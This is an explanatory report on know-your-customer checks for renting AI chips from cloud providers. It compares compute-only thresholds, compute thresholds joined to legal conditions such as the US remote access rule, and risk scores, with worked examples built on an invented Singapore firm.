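# Scoring Cloud Customers by Compute, Location, Ownership and Workload

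## How cloud providers check customers and which signals they can weigh

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks in cloud computing are the steps a provider takes to establish who a customer is and what it wants the service for. Banks have run such checks for decades. The US government began seeking them from cloud providers around 2021, and pressed harder once it became clear that a company can train an advanced AI model on rented chips without owning any. A large provider has too many customers to investigate them all in depth, and nearly all are harmless, so someone has to decide which ones to examine more closely and on what evidence.

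### Renting AI chips

Developers train and run large AI models on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), in clusters that range from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands. Many developers don't own that much hardware, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the upfront cost of data centers and to economies of scale. They usually rent it from cloud providers instead. *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) defines cloud computing as an arrangement in which customers specify workloads, or sets of computing tasks, and the provider executes them. The chips stay in the data center, and the customer logs in over the internet and typically pays by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour).

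Renting out chips gives the supplier more control than selling them. An exporter cannot take a chip back once it has left the country, or govern what the buyer does with it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer is using and can switch off access at any time. This applies to renting raw computing power. Someone using a finished chatbot also uses the cloud but does not control general-purpose hardware, and Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their proposals.

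Up to six parties can be involved in one rental. The chip owner bought the hardware. The data-center operator runs the building and its power, cooling and network connections. The cloud provider sells access to the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together held about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion cloud infrastructure market in 2024, often fill all three roles themselves, while smaller clouds may lease their space or chips from someone else. A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it on, often bundled with its own services. The customer signs the contract and pays. The end user runs the work, and may be the customer, one of its clients or a sister company.

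A provider is likely to know less about the end user with each extra party between them, and it may know nothing about a user who buys through a reseller. The US Commerce Department's proposed cloud KYC rule of January 2024, described in Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), would therefore have covered resellers too. Under US export controls, the government already expects risk-based due diligence from data centers, their customers and their suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

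### Why governments want some customers checked

Allison and Triolo trace the American push to three policies that began separately. The oldest concerns hacking. In 2020 investigators uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks, partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

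Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the country's most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but at first they did not cover rented chips. Reuters found in Chinese procurement documents that Shenzhen University had used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. A fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited the case in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) and added that US cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

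Regulators have imposed some narrower duties. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires the recipient of the chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote access rule, which BIS (2026) said is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

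The third motive is to help governments track frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which they mostly learn about from the companies that build them. Egan and Heim argue that officials could use records of who uses the most computing power to identify the leading firms, including those that haven't volunteered any information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, adopted part of this idea by calling for reports on foreign customers who train very large models on US clouds.

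### KYC checks and enhanced checks

A know-your-customer (KYC) check begins with identity. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, sets the international standard for banks. Its Caribbean counterpart publishes the text as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, which requires banks to verify the customer's identity from independent documents, identify the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep checking that the customer's behavior fits that purpose. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the register names someone else. The US has its own version of these rules under the Bank Secrecy Act.

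Enhanced checks are the deeper checks a firm reserves for customers it judges to be higher risk. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, describes them as collecting additional information, such as the source of a customer's funds, its financial statements, or its major customers and suppliers. Under the international standard, a bank may also need senior management's approval to keep the customer, and must monitor the account more closely.

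A basic check on cloud customers would resemble the one a bank runs when a business opens an account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a provider verifying beneficial ownership, key personnel and the stated purpose of large-scale computing. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, directors, board members and the nationality of every beneficial owner. For an enhanced check, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the most thorough banking checks, in which a bank may commission an intelligence report on a customer or its owners. Such reports take time and money, so few would propose them for customers renting very little compute.

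### The five signals

A signal is any observable fact about a customer that a provider or regulator uses to judge how risky that customer is. Proposals for cloud checks use five signals.

Compute volume is how much computing power a customer rents, and it is meant to indicate whether the customer could train or run a very capable model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum that a provider can work out from its billing and usage logs:

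compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. If a hypothetical mid-sized firm rents 500 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40 percent of that, the firm uses about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The provider can calculate this without looking at the firm's code or data, but it cannot count what the firm rents from other providers.

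A customer's location, meaning where it is based or logs in from, roughly indicates which government's laws and demands it answers to. Ownership and state ties are meant to show who controls the customer and who would gain from its work. US export law distinguishes location from ownership. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered, even if the company itself is in another country. If the invented firm had its office in Singapore and its ultimate parent in Shenzhen, only its ownership would stand out.

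Chip type indicates whether a customer is renting hardware that matters for advanced AI or that the customer could not lawfully buy. The US measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000.

A job's workload pattern is the trace it leaves in billing and performance records, such as power draw, chip utilization and network traffic. It doesn't include the job's code or data. Providers would use it to tell what kind of work a customer is doing, especially whether the customer is training a new model or running a finished one. Suppose the Singapore firm says it runs a customer-service chatbot. If its chips work at a constant rate day and night and exchange almost nothing with the internet, that looks more like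 training.

### Three ways to turn signals into a decision

The simplest rule is a single threshold on compute volume. Compute-only tiers use several thresholds, with deeper checks above each one. A threshold with fixed conditions applies only if compute passes a set level and other listed facts also hold. For example, the remote access rule combines a limit measured in total processing performance (TPP) with a test of headquarters or ultimate parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A risk score combines several signals into a number or grade, which the provider uses to decide how closely to check the customer. Banks rate their customers in a similar way.

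The invented firm shows where a compute threshold, a fixed condition and a score give different results. In this example, whose numbers are all made up, the compute threshold is 400 chips. The fixed condition is an ultimate parent with headquarters in Country Group D:5, the US export-control list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The score gives 3 points for more than 400 chips or 2 points for 200 to 400, 3 for a parent in a D:5 country, 1 for advanced chips and 1 for a workload pattern that does not fit the stated purpose. A Singapore address adds no points. Customers who reach 6 points get enhanced checks.

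| Form of decision | 500 chips, parent in Shenzhen | 500 chips, parent in Copenhagen | 300 chips, parent in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Enhanced checks | Enhanced checks | Basic checks |
| Threshold with fixed conditions | Enhanced checks | Basic checks | Basic checks |
| Risk score | Enhanced checks (8 points) | Basic checks (5 points) | Enhanced checks (7 points) |

The firm as first described gets enhanced checks under every form. If it had a Danish parent, two of the forms would no longer require them. If it rented only 300 chips, a different two would no longer require them, and only the score still would. That result depends on the score's cut-off. If the cut-off were 8 points instead of 6, the firm with 300 chips would get basic checks under the score too.

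Proposals can combine these forms. Egan and Heim would use a compute threshold to decide which customers the scheme covers. Providers would then compare those customers with "high-risk" profiles that the government defines, using factors such as ties to a country of concern or funding from an unclear source.

### What counts as a good test, and for which harm

Three statistical terms help in comparing these rules. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are of concern. Recall is the share of customers of concern whom the rule flags. The base rate is the share of all customers who are of concern, and when it is very low, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are of concern, and that a test catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Recall is 90 percent, but the test also flags about 500 innocent customers,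 so precision is under 2 percent.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the people on the list. Being asked for ownership papers is a nuisance, but being reported to a regulator is much worse. For this reason, Heim and colleagues warn that software for classifying workloads could be unfit for real use with an error rate as low as 5 percent.

The three terms have no clear meaning until someone specifies what the customers are "of concern" for. A scheme may target access by a rival state, the development of dangerous models, or cybercrime, which involve different people and activities. Ownership is directly relevant to the first. It is less useful than compute volume for the second, since a domestic company with impeccable owners may be training the most dangerous model in the country. A criminal gang that wants servers to launch attacks from may need no AI chips and would fall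 below any compute threshold. Checking whether its name and credit card are genuine would probably do more good than anything on the list of five.

A signal can also fail to match the harm within a single category. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models, which don't take massive amounts of compute, already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They would leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would flood the government with information and burden the whole industry. Using AI to hunt for weaknesses in other people's software might take a lot of compute, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls it uncertain whether such use is, or will remain, exceptional enough for a cloud provider to notice.

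Views differ on whether compute volume alone should decide which customers face enhanced checks, or whether providers should also weigh location, ownership, chip type and workload pattern. Some hold that compute alone is enough, because providers already measure it and it is hard to dispute. Others would combine a compute threshold with a few fixed legal conditions, such as where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so that the rule covers only the customers a government is worried about. Supporters of a risk score want to combine many signals because they think no single fact shows how risky a customer is, and they accept that someone must then choose the weights.

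## The case for setting tiers by compute alone

Supporters of compute-only tiers think a provider need only know how much computing power a customer rents to decide how closely to check it. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of compute, so a developer without its own data center has to rent a great deal. The provider's bills already contain the total, an auditor can check it, and it works the same way for every customer, whatever their data or nationality. Very few customers rent that much, so a threshold would burden few of them. It would also leave providers and officials little room to treat customers differently on a hunch.

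### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim made an early version of this argument in their 2023 proposal. Their threshold is a total number of operations, initially about as many as went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. Only a handful of models had used that much. Any customer approaching the threshold would go through identity checks and enhanced checks, wherever it came from. Everyone else might get a lighter check under the identity rules that President Trump ordered in 2021. Compute alone would therefore decide the level of checking, and the high-risk profiles would matter only afterwards.

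Proponents of compute-only tiers expected few borderline cases. Frontier training costs orders of magnitude more than ordinary AI work, so they thought most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They inferred this from training costs and the small number of frontier developers, and had no customer records to confirm it. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars also usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would know about the order in advance and may already check that the buyer can pay.

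In December 2023 the same two researchers sent the Commerce Department a comment with more figures. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order on AI. They calculated that a developer would need at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to do that much computing in 60 days, at 40 percent utilization. At $5 per chip-hour, the bill would be:

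48,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours × $5 ≈ $350 million

By one estimate, fewer than a dozen organizations trained models on this scale. Banks, by contrast, have to check every customer, which cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the US and Canada in 2022.

The comment also advised against imposing blanket limits on whole countries for now. Heim and Egan worried that a ban would reduce American providers' market share and encourage China to build its own capacity. They also saw less need to act early, since providers can cut off customers later. Providers would choose which customers to examine by the amount of compute they use, but would have to refuse any compute above the threshold to organizations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties under US export restrictions.

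### What governments have proposed and enacted

The cloud rule that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024 did not rely on compute alone. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained a "large" AI model with capabilities that someone could use in cyberattacks, but the rule left open what counted as large. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that the department set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. BSA, a software industry group, said it could support know-your-customer (KYC) requirements if they focused on the most capable models.

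California came closer to setting tiers by compute alone with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that its legislature considered in 2024. The bill would have required operators of computing clusters to follow written procedures whenever a customer of any nationality used enough compute to train a covered model. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down that customer's computing, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill originally defined a covered model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, and later versions added a training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill.

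Compute thresholds have had more success in regulating AI developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations as in force and the American threshold of 10^26 as revoked. But the EU threshold places duties on the company that builds a model and doesn't determine which customers a cloud provider should check. The American remote access rule does concern cloud customers, but according to Morrison Foerster it also depends on where a company is headquartered. Compute-only tiers for cloud customers are still only a proposal in the US.

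### Metering, equal treatment and burden

The claim that providers already have each customer's compute total holds up well. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), industry associations told the Commerce Department that providers don't readily have information about their customers' AI training practices. This favors a rule that needs only the compute total from the bill over one that depends on what a customer is training.

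The total overstates the size of any one training run. Egan and Heim note that developers also run many experiments, and that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself. A customer whose final run took 3 × 10^25 operations might therefore use up to 1.2 × 10^26 in all, and cross a 10^26 threshold without training a model that large. This error seems tolerable for a rule that only triggers checks.

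Providers probably already know something about their biggest customers, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers this "informal awareness" no substitute for structured verification and reporting. Heim and Egan add that a company may do no more than the law requires, especially when stricter checks would lose it business.

A compute threshold is also the same for every customer, and customers can find out in advance whether they will exceed it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) considered adding other technical measures, such as memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but concluded that they were too complex and variable for a clear trigger and would work better in secondary checks.

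Someone still has to choose the threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that none of the policies using 10^25 or 10^26 included a justification for choosing that figure over a larger or smaller one. Discretion therefore moves from judging individual customers to setting the rule. That is still an improvement if the worry is favoritism, since a regulator who sets one public number has fewer chances to favor anyone than a provider who judges each customer separately.

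The number of customers affected is less certain, because a fixed threshold gets easier to reach as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that the computing power a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years. They put the cost of a 10^26 run at $70 million, a fifth of Heim and Egan's estimate. The difference is mostly due to their assumed price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year.

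Even 165 is small compared with the customer list of a large cloud provider, and some developers will account for several models each or train on their own chips. Customers who aren't training anything may be a bigger burden. Heim and Egan acknowledge that running a finished model for many users can take more compute than training it. If the threshold counts everything a customer rents, it will also cover chatbots and other popular services, which a forecast of trained models leaves out.

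### How well compute tracks capability

Most research on this question concerns training compute, the number of operations used to train one model. Heim and Koessler, who offer the fullest defense of thresholds based on training compute, link it to risk through three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

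Supporters of compute thresholds prefer them to the alternatives for deciding where to look first. A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. Compute is also hard to game, because with a given algorithm, a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold ends up with a weaker model. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that capability tests can miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, even though some small models beat larger ones.

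Hooker begins her case against thresholds with those small models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. In an older example from image recognition, a system that learned to classify cats in 2012 needed 16,000 processor cores, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. She argues that better data and training methods have often produced the gains that people credit to scale.

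Her language-model examples count parameters, but training compute also depends on how much data a model is trained on, so a small model trained on a huge amount of data can use a lot of compute. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and finds that models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later. That is 225 times fewer parameters, but for the same reason, compute may not have fallen by as much.

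Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different things. The most capable models may be those trained with the most compute, even as the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. If a government wants to know who is at the frontier, this decline matters little. If it wants to find everyone who could build a model above some fixed level of danger, a fixed threshold will miss more of them every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support thresholds and want a worldwide limit on training, accept that progress will soon make any fixed number obsolete. They propose that an expert panel revise it regularly.

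A customer can also start from a model that someone else has trained. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. One of these improvements is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. It usually takes about 1 percent of the original run's compute. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^26 operations to train might therefore need only 10^24, far below both the American and European thresholds.

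Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep developers below thresholds entirely. Someone still had to train the larger model, but that compute would be recorded under a different customer, or under no customer if the larger model's developer owned its chips. A regulator would need measurements of how much compute distillation saves to know how many customers would fall below a given tier this way.

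The newest criticism concerns inference, which means running a finished model. A model can often do better if it spends more compute on each question, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as those above it. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. However, the same paper argues that a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't put 100,000 times its usual inference compute to good use. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that relies on heavy inference. He finds that the European, American and British threshold schemes all ignore inference.

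This is a serious problem for a threshold on training compute, but a smaller one for tiers based on what a customer rents. A developer who uses less compute for training and much more for inference still uses chip-hours that the provider bills for. Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal, but a count of all rented compute would include it, and would also include busy chatbots. Counting inference doesn't address fine-tuning, distillation or better algorithms, which all reduce the chip-hours a customer is billed for, or models small enough to run on a customer's own computer.

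Splitting a training run among several providers could also keep each provider's share below the threshold. Hyperdimensional argues that publishing a compute threshold shows anyone who wants to avoid checks exactly how to do it. Splitting a run is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates over long distances, and Hyperdimensional concedes that it may never work across data centers with different owners.

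### Who holds the compute, and the first-filter reply

The central objection is that, even if compute tracked capability perfectly, it would measure only what a customer could do, not who the customer is or what it wants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they accessed remotely in Southeast Asia. If ByteDance and a Swiss drug company rented the same number of chips, compute-only tiers would give them the same check, though an American export official would probably be concerned only about ByteDance. That official might also care about a much smaller Chinese customer, such as Shenzhen University, which could rent controlled chips while staying far below a frontier threshold.

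The objection therefore matters most to people who want to keep computing power from a rival state. Those who worry about dangerous models from any country may see equal treatment as an advantage.

Defenders reply that compute only has to serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light requirements that a regulator can later lift, and that burdensome or final decisions need better evidence. They note that the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a fuller risk assessment. Similarly, the EU requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users, though a platform of that size may be harmless. A cloud provider would likewise ask every customer that uses a very large amount of compute for its ownership papers and purpose, and would use judgment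 only on those customers.

Some critics of thresholds accept this limited role. Ansari calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that can't govern what happens after training. Hooker wants larger changes, with a threshold that moves each year with the range of models released and a risk index that combines several measures instead of using compute alone. Heim and Koessler respond that her essay misrepresents the existing laws, which mostly use compute to decide which models need a closer look.

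The reply convincingly answers the complaint about false alarms. The Swiss drug company would have to supply some documents, and the provider could then leave it alone. But the reply brings discretion back at the next stage, because someone must decide what to do about ByteDance once its documents arrive, and they can't decide that from its compute use.

The reply is much weaker on the customers a threshold misses, because a provider can't apply later judgment to someone it never examines. As a partial remedy, Heim and Egan propose that providers report every six months how much compute they supply to each region, including small rentals. A sudden rise in small rentals by customers in China might alert officials, but they couldn't tell from the totals which customers to examine.

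## The case for a compute threshold joined to fixed legal conditions

A government that worries mainly about China can treat ByteDance differently from a Swiss drug company by keeping a compute threshold and adding legal conditions that a customer either meets or doesn't. Nobody then has to decide how much each fact should count.

The main example is the US remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), in force since November 19, 2026. The rule determines who needs a government license, a heavier consequence than enhanced checks, but a provider could use the same kind of test to decide which customers to check.

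The rule took effect before the public had commented because the Commerce Department issued it as an interim final rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule that it had not written itself.

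### The test, step by step

The rule controls the chips and regulates cloud rentals only through them. The bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. Anyone who exports covered chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that serves certain customers.

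The test begins with the type of chip. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as those in two entries of the US export-control list, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, plus related products, software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, is in the first entry but outside this control. Exporters can often ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product, but they can't do so here, so a covered chip is still subject to the rule when it is built into a Taiwanese server.

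The next condition is that the data center must provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of its chips' total processing performance. A single site can reach this total, as can several "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The compute must also go to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Hong Kong counts as part of China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore meets the condition, and so does a Shenzhen company that logs in from Singapore. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies to a customer that buys through a reseller.

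The fourth condition is "knowledge", which US export regulations define broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by never asking who will use the data center. But if a seller asks careful questions and the customer deceives it, the seller may well lack the knowledge that the rule requires.

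Finally, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and considers their systems a smaller threat to national security. The test as a whole looks like this:

license required = covered chips AND more than 12,000,000 TPP AND (headquarters OR ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau) AND knowledge AND NOT a commercial recommender system

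This line uses all five signals. Chip type determines which hardware counts, and compute volume supplies the number. The headquarters condition combines location and ownership. The recommender exemption depends on what the customer's jobs do, which a provider would have to learn from the customer or infer from the workload pattern.

The test doesn't weight the signals, and a strong result on one can't make up for the absence of another. A weapons laboratory in Beijing that rents slightly less compute than the threshold needs no license under this test, although other export controls may well apply. A Danish company that rents a hundred times the threshold still doesn't meet the headquarters condition.

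### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

US export rules define total processing performance for a chip as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers normally count the two operations separately, so the speed on a data sheet only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

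Nvidia rates the standard server version of its H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. Both speeds are for ordinary "dense" calculations. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip half the numbers. Anyone who used those figures by mistake would calculate half the correct number of chips.

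12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 334 B200s

The real rule's answer for the invented Singapore firm with 500 chips and a parent in Shenzhen depends on the type of chip. The table assumes that the firm is the data center's only customer with a Chinese parent, that the chip seller knows all the facts, and that the data center is in a country with no separate license requirement.

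| What the firm rents | Ultimate parent | Aggregate TPP | License required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s for a language model | Shenzhen | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 B200s for a language model | Shenzhen | 18 million | Yes |
| 500 B200s for a language model | Copenhagen | 18 million | No |
| 500 B200s for a commercial recommender system | Shenzhen | 18 million | No |

The threshold is far lower than any that supporters of compute-only tiers have proposed. At the utilization Heim and Egan assumed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. An ordinary startup could afford to rent that many for a day, which would cost between $33,000 and $91,000 at the $1.80 to $5 per chip-hour assumed in the papers on compute thresholds.

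A compute-only tier set this low would cover many harmless companies, which is roughly why Egan and Heim rejected a low threshold. The headquarters condition excludes most of those companies. This seems to be the best argument for combining the two, because a government can target much smaller users of compute if it first narrows down which companies it is concerned with.

### Licenses, later changes and existing customers

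A company that meets all the conditions can still apply for a license, and officials review applications case by case. The rule's summary and background don't list which applicants will succeed. A data center operator can therefore predict fairly well whether it needs a license, but much less well whether it will get one.

The test still applies after the chips arrive. Suppose a data center in Norway buys 2,000 B200s for European customers, and a year later rents 500 of them to a Chinese AI company. Under US export law, a change in an item's use within a foreign country is a transfer, so the owner or operator now needs a license even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

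Data centers that already provided this much compute to such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." Qualifying chips already on the way when the rule took effect got a separate 30-day grace period.

The legal status of these older services is unclear, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. An operator who relied on the bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think renting to a Chinese company was lawful. Whether or not the operator broke any law in the past, the threat of losing future chips gives it a strong incentive to comply.

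### The five countries

The rule's second license requirement now applies to anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Diversion means that chips sold to a buyer in one country end up with someone else, in this case mostly in China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

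Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. They are still subject to the first requirement. An American cloud company can fill a data center in Malaysia without a license, but it needs one if that data center provides enough compute to ByteDance for anything besides recommendations.

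This country test has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold and doesn't depend on who the final customers are. A supplier has to apply to provide 100 chips to a Malaysian company serving Malaysian hospitals, but only has to report providing 10,000 to a US-owned company in Malaysia serving the same hospitals. That may be reasonable if American owners are easier to supervise and punish, but the location of a company's headquarters is a rough proxy for its trustworthiness. The test also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets.

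Some evidence suggests that diversion is large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s, if each accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with customs data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China.

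Much of that gap has an innocent cause. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The prices are more telling. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider possible only if many of them contained AI chips. This is a plausible inference, but it relies on averages for a customs category that also includes ordinary servers. This evidence supports the country list much more than the headquarters test, because a smuggled chip is no longer in a data center where anyone checks customers.

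### The case for fixed conditions

A compute threshold with fixed legal conditions is predictable. A data center operator can multiply the number of chips it plans to rent out by their TPP and check where the customer's ultimate parent is based. If either the total or the location falls outside the rule, the operator needs no license under the headquarters test. A company in Copenhagen can be sure that renting more chips won't make it a suspect. Under a score, it would have to guess how the provider weighs a sudden jump in use or an unusual workload pattern.

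Two providers should also reach the same answer about the same customer. Otherwise, customers can shop around, and a lenient provider gains business from a strict one. With fixed conditions, a provider can be lenient only by misstating a fact, which an investigator can prove by finding the real ownership papers. Proving that a provider gave a signal too little weight would be much harder.

Fixed conditions also make the political choice visible. Deciding that a headquarters in China matters and one in Switzerland doesn't is a foreign policy judgment. The government made that judgment in a published rule and has to accept comments on it. A cloud provider that gave points for Chinese ownership would make a similar judgment in private, possibly with little idea of what worries the government.

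These arguments apply only to harms that fit the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned about foreign militaries and intelligence services using advanced models to develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage, and a customer's ultimate parent is some evidence of who could obtain the model. The rule would do little for someone worried about dangerous models regardless of their country of origin.

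### Sharp edges

Any yes-or-no test will treat some nearly identical customers differently. A Chinese customer with 757 H100s is just under the threshold, and one with 758 is just over. That alone is tolerable, since speed limits and tax thresholds work the same way. The problem is more serious when the test misses a customer that clearly does more of what the government wanted to prevent than the customers it catches.

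TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer keeps them. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years gets more than 130 times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a week, yet only the second exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. A threshold counted in operations or chip-hours would rank the two correctly, but an exporter could not apply it before the sale, when nobody knows how long a customer will stay. TPP therefore suits a law about shipping hardware better than one about using it.

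The license also leaves a gap based on location, because it covers exports and transfers abroad but not chips that stay in the US. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the US and use it from overseas. Renting the same chips to the same customer for the same model could therefore require a license in Norway but not in Virginia. This leaves out a large part of what the original KYC proposals were for, since President Trump's 2021 order was about the foreign customers of American cloud companies.

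The rule's background section sometimes refers to compute for "an entity" and sometimes to compute for "companies," so it is unclear whose compute should be added together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s from one data center. Each is far below the threshold, but their combined 1,000 chips exceed it. Counting them together would catch a single developer renting under ten names, but it would also make a startup's legal position depend on who else rents from the same data center.

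The rule adds up compute across separate sites only if the data centers are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule might combine them, and to consider keeping compute for D:5 and Macau customers separate from the rest. A Chinese company could presumably rent 700 H100s at each of seven unlinked sites, or 4,900 in total. This would not help much with training one large model, because training needs fast connections between the sites, and those connections are roughly what would make the sites count as linked. It could help a lot with running a finished model, since each site can serve different users without exchanging data with the others.

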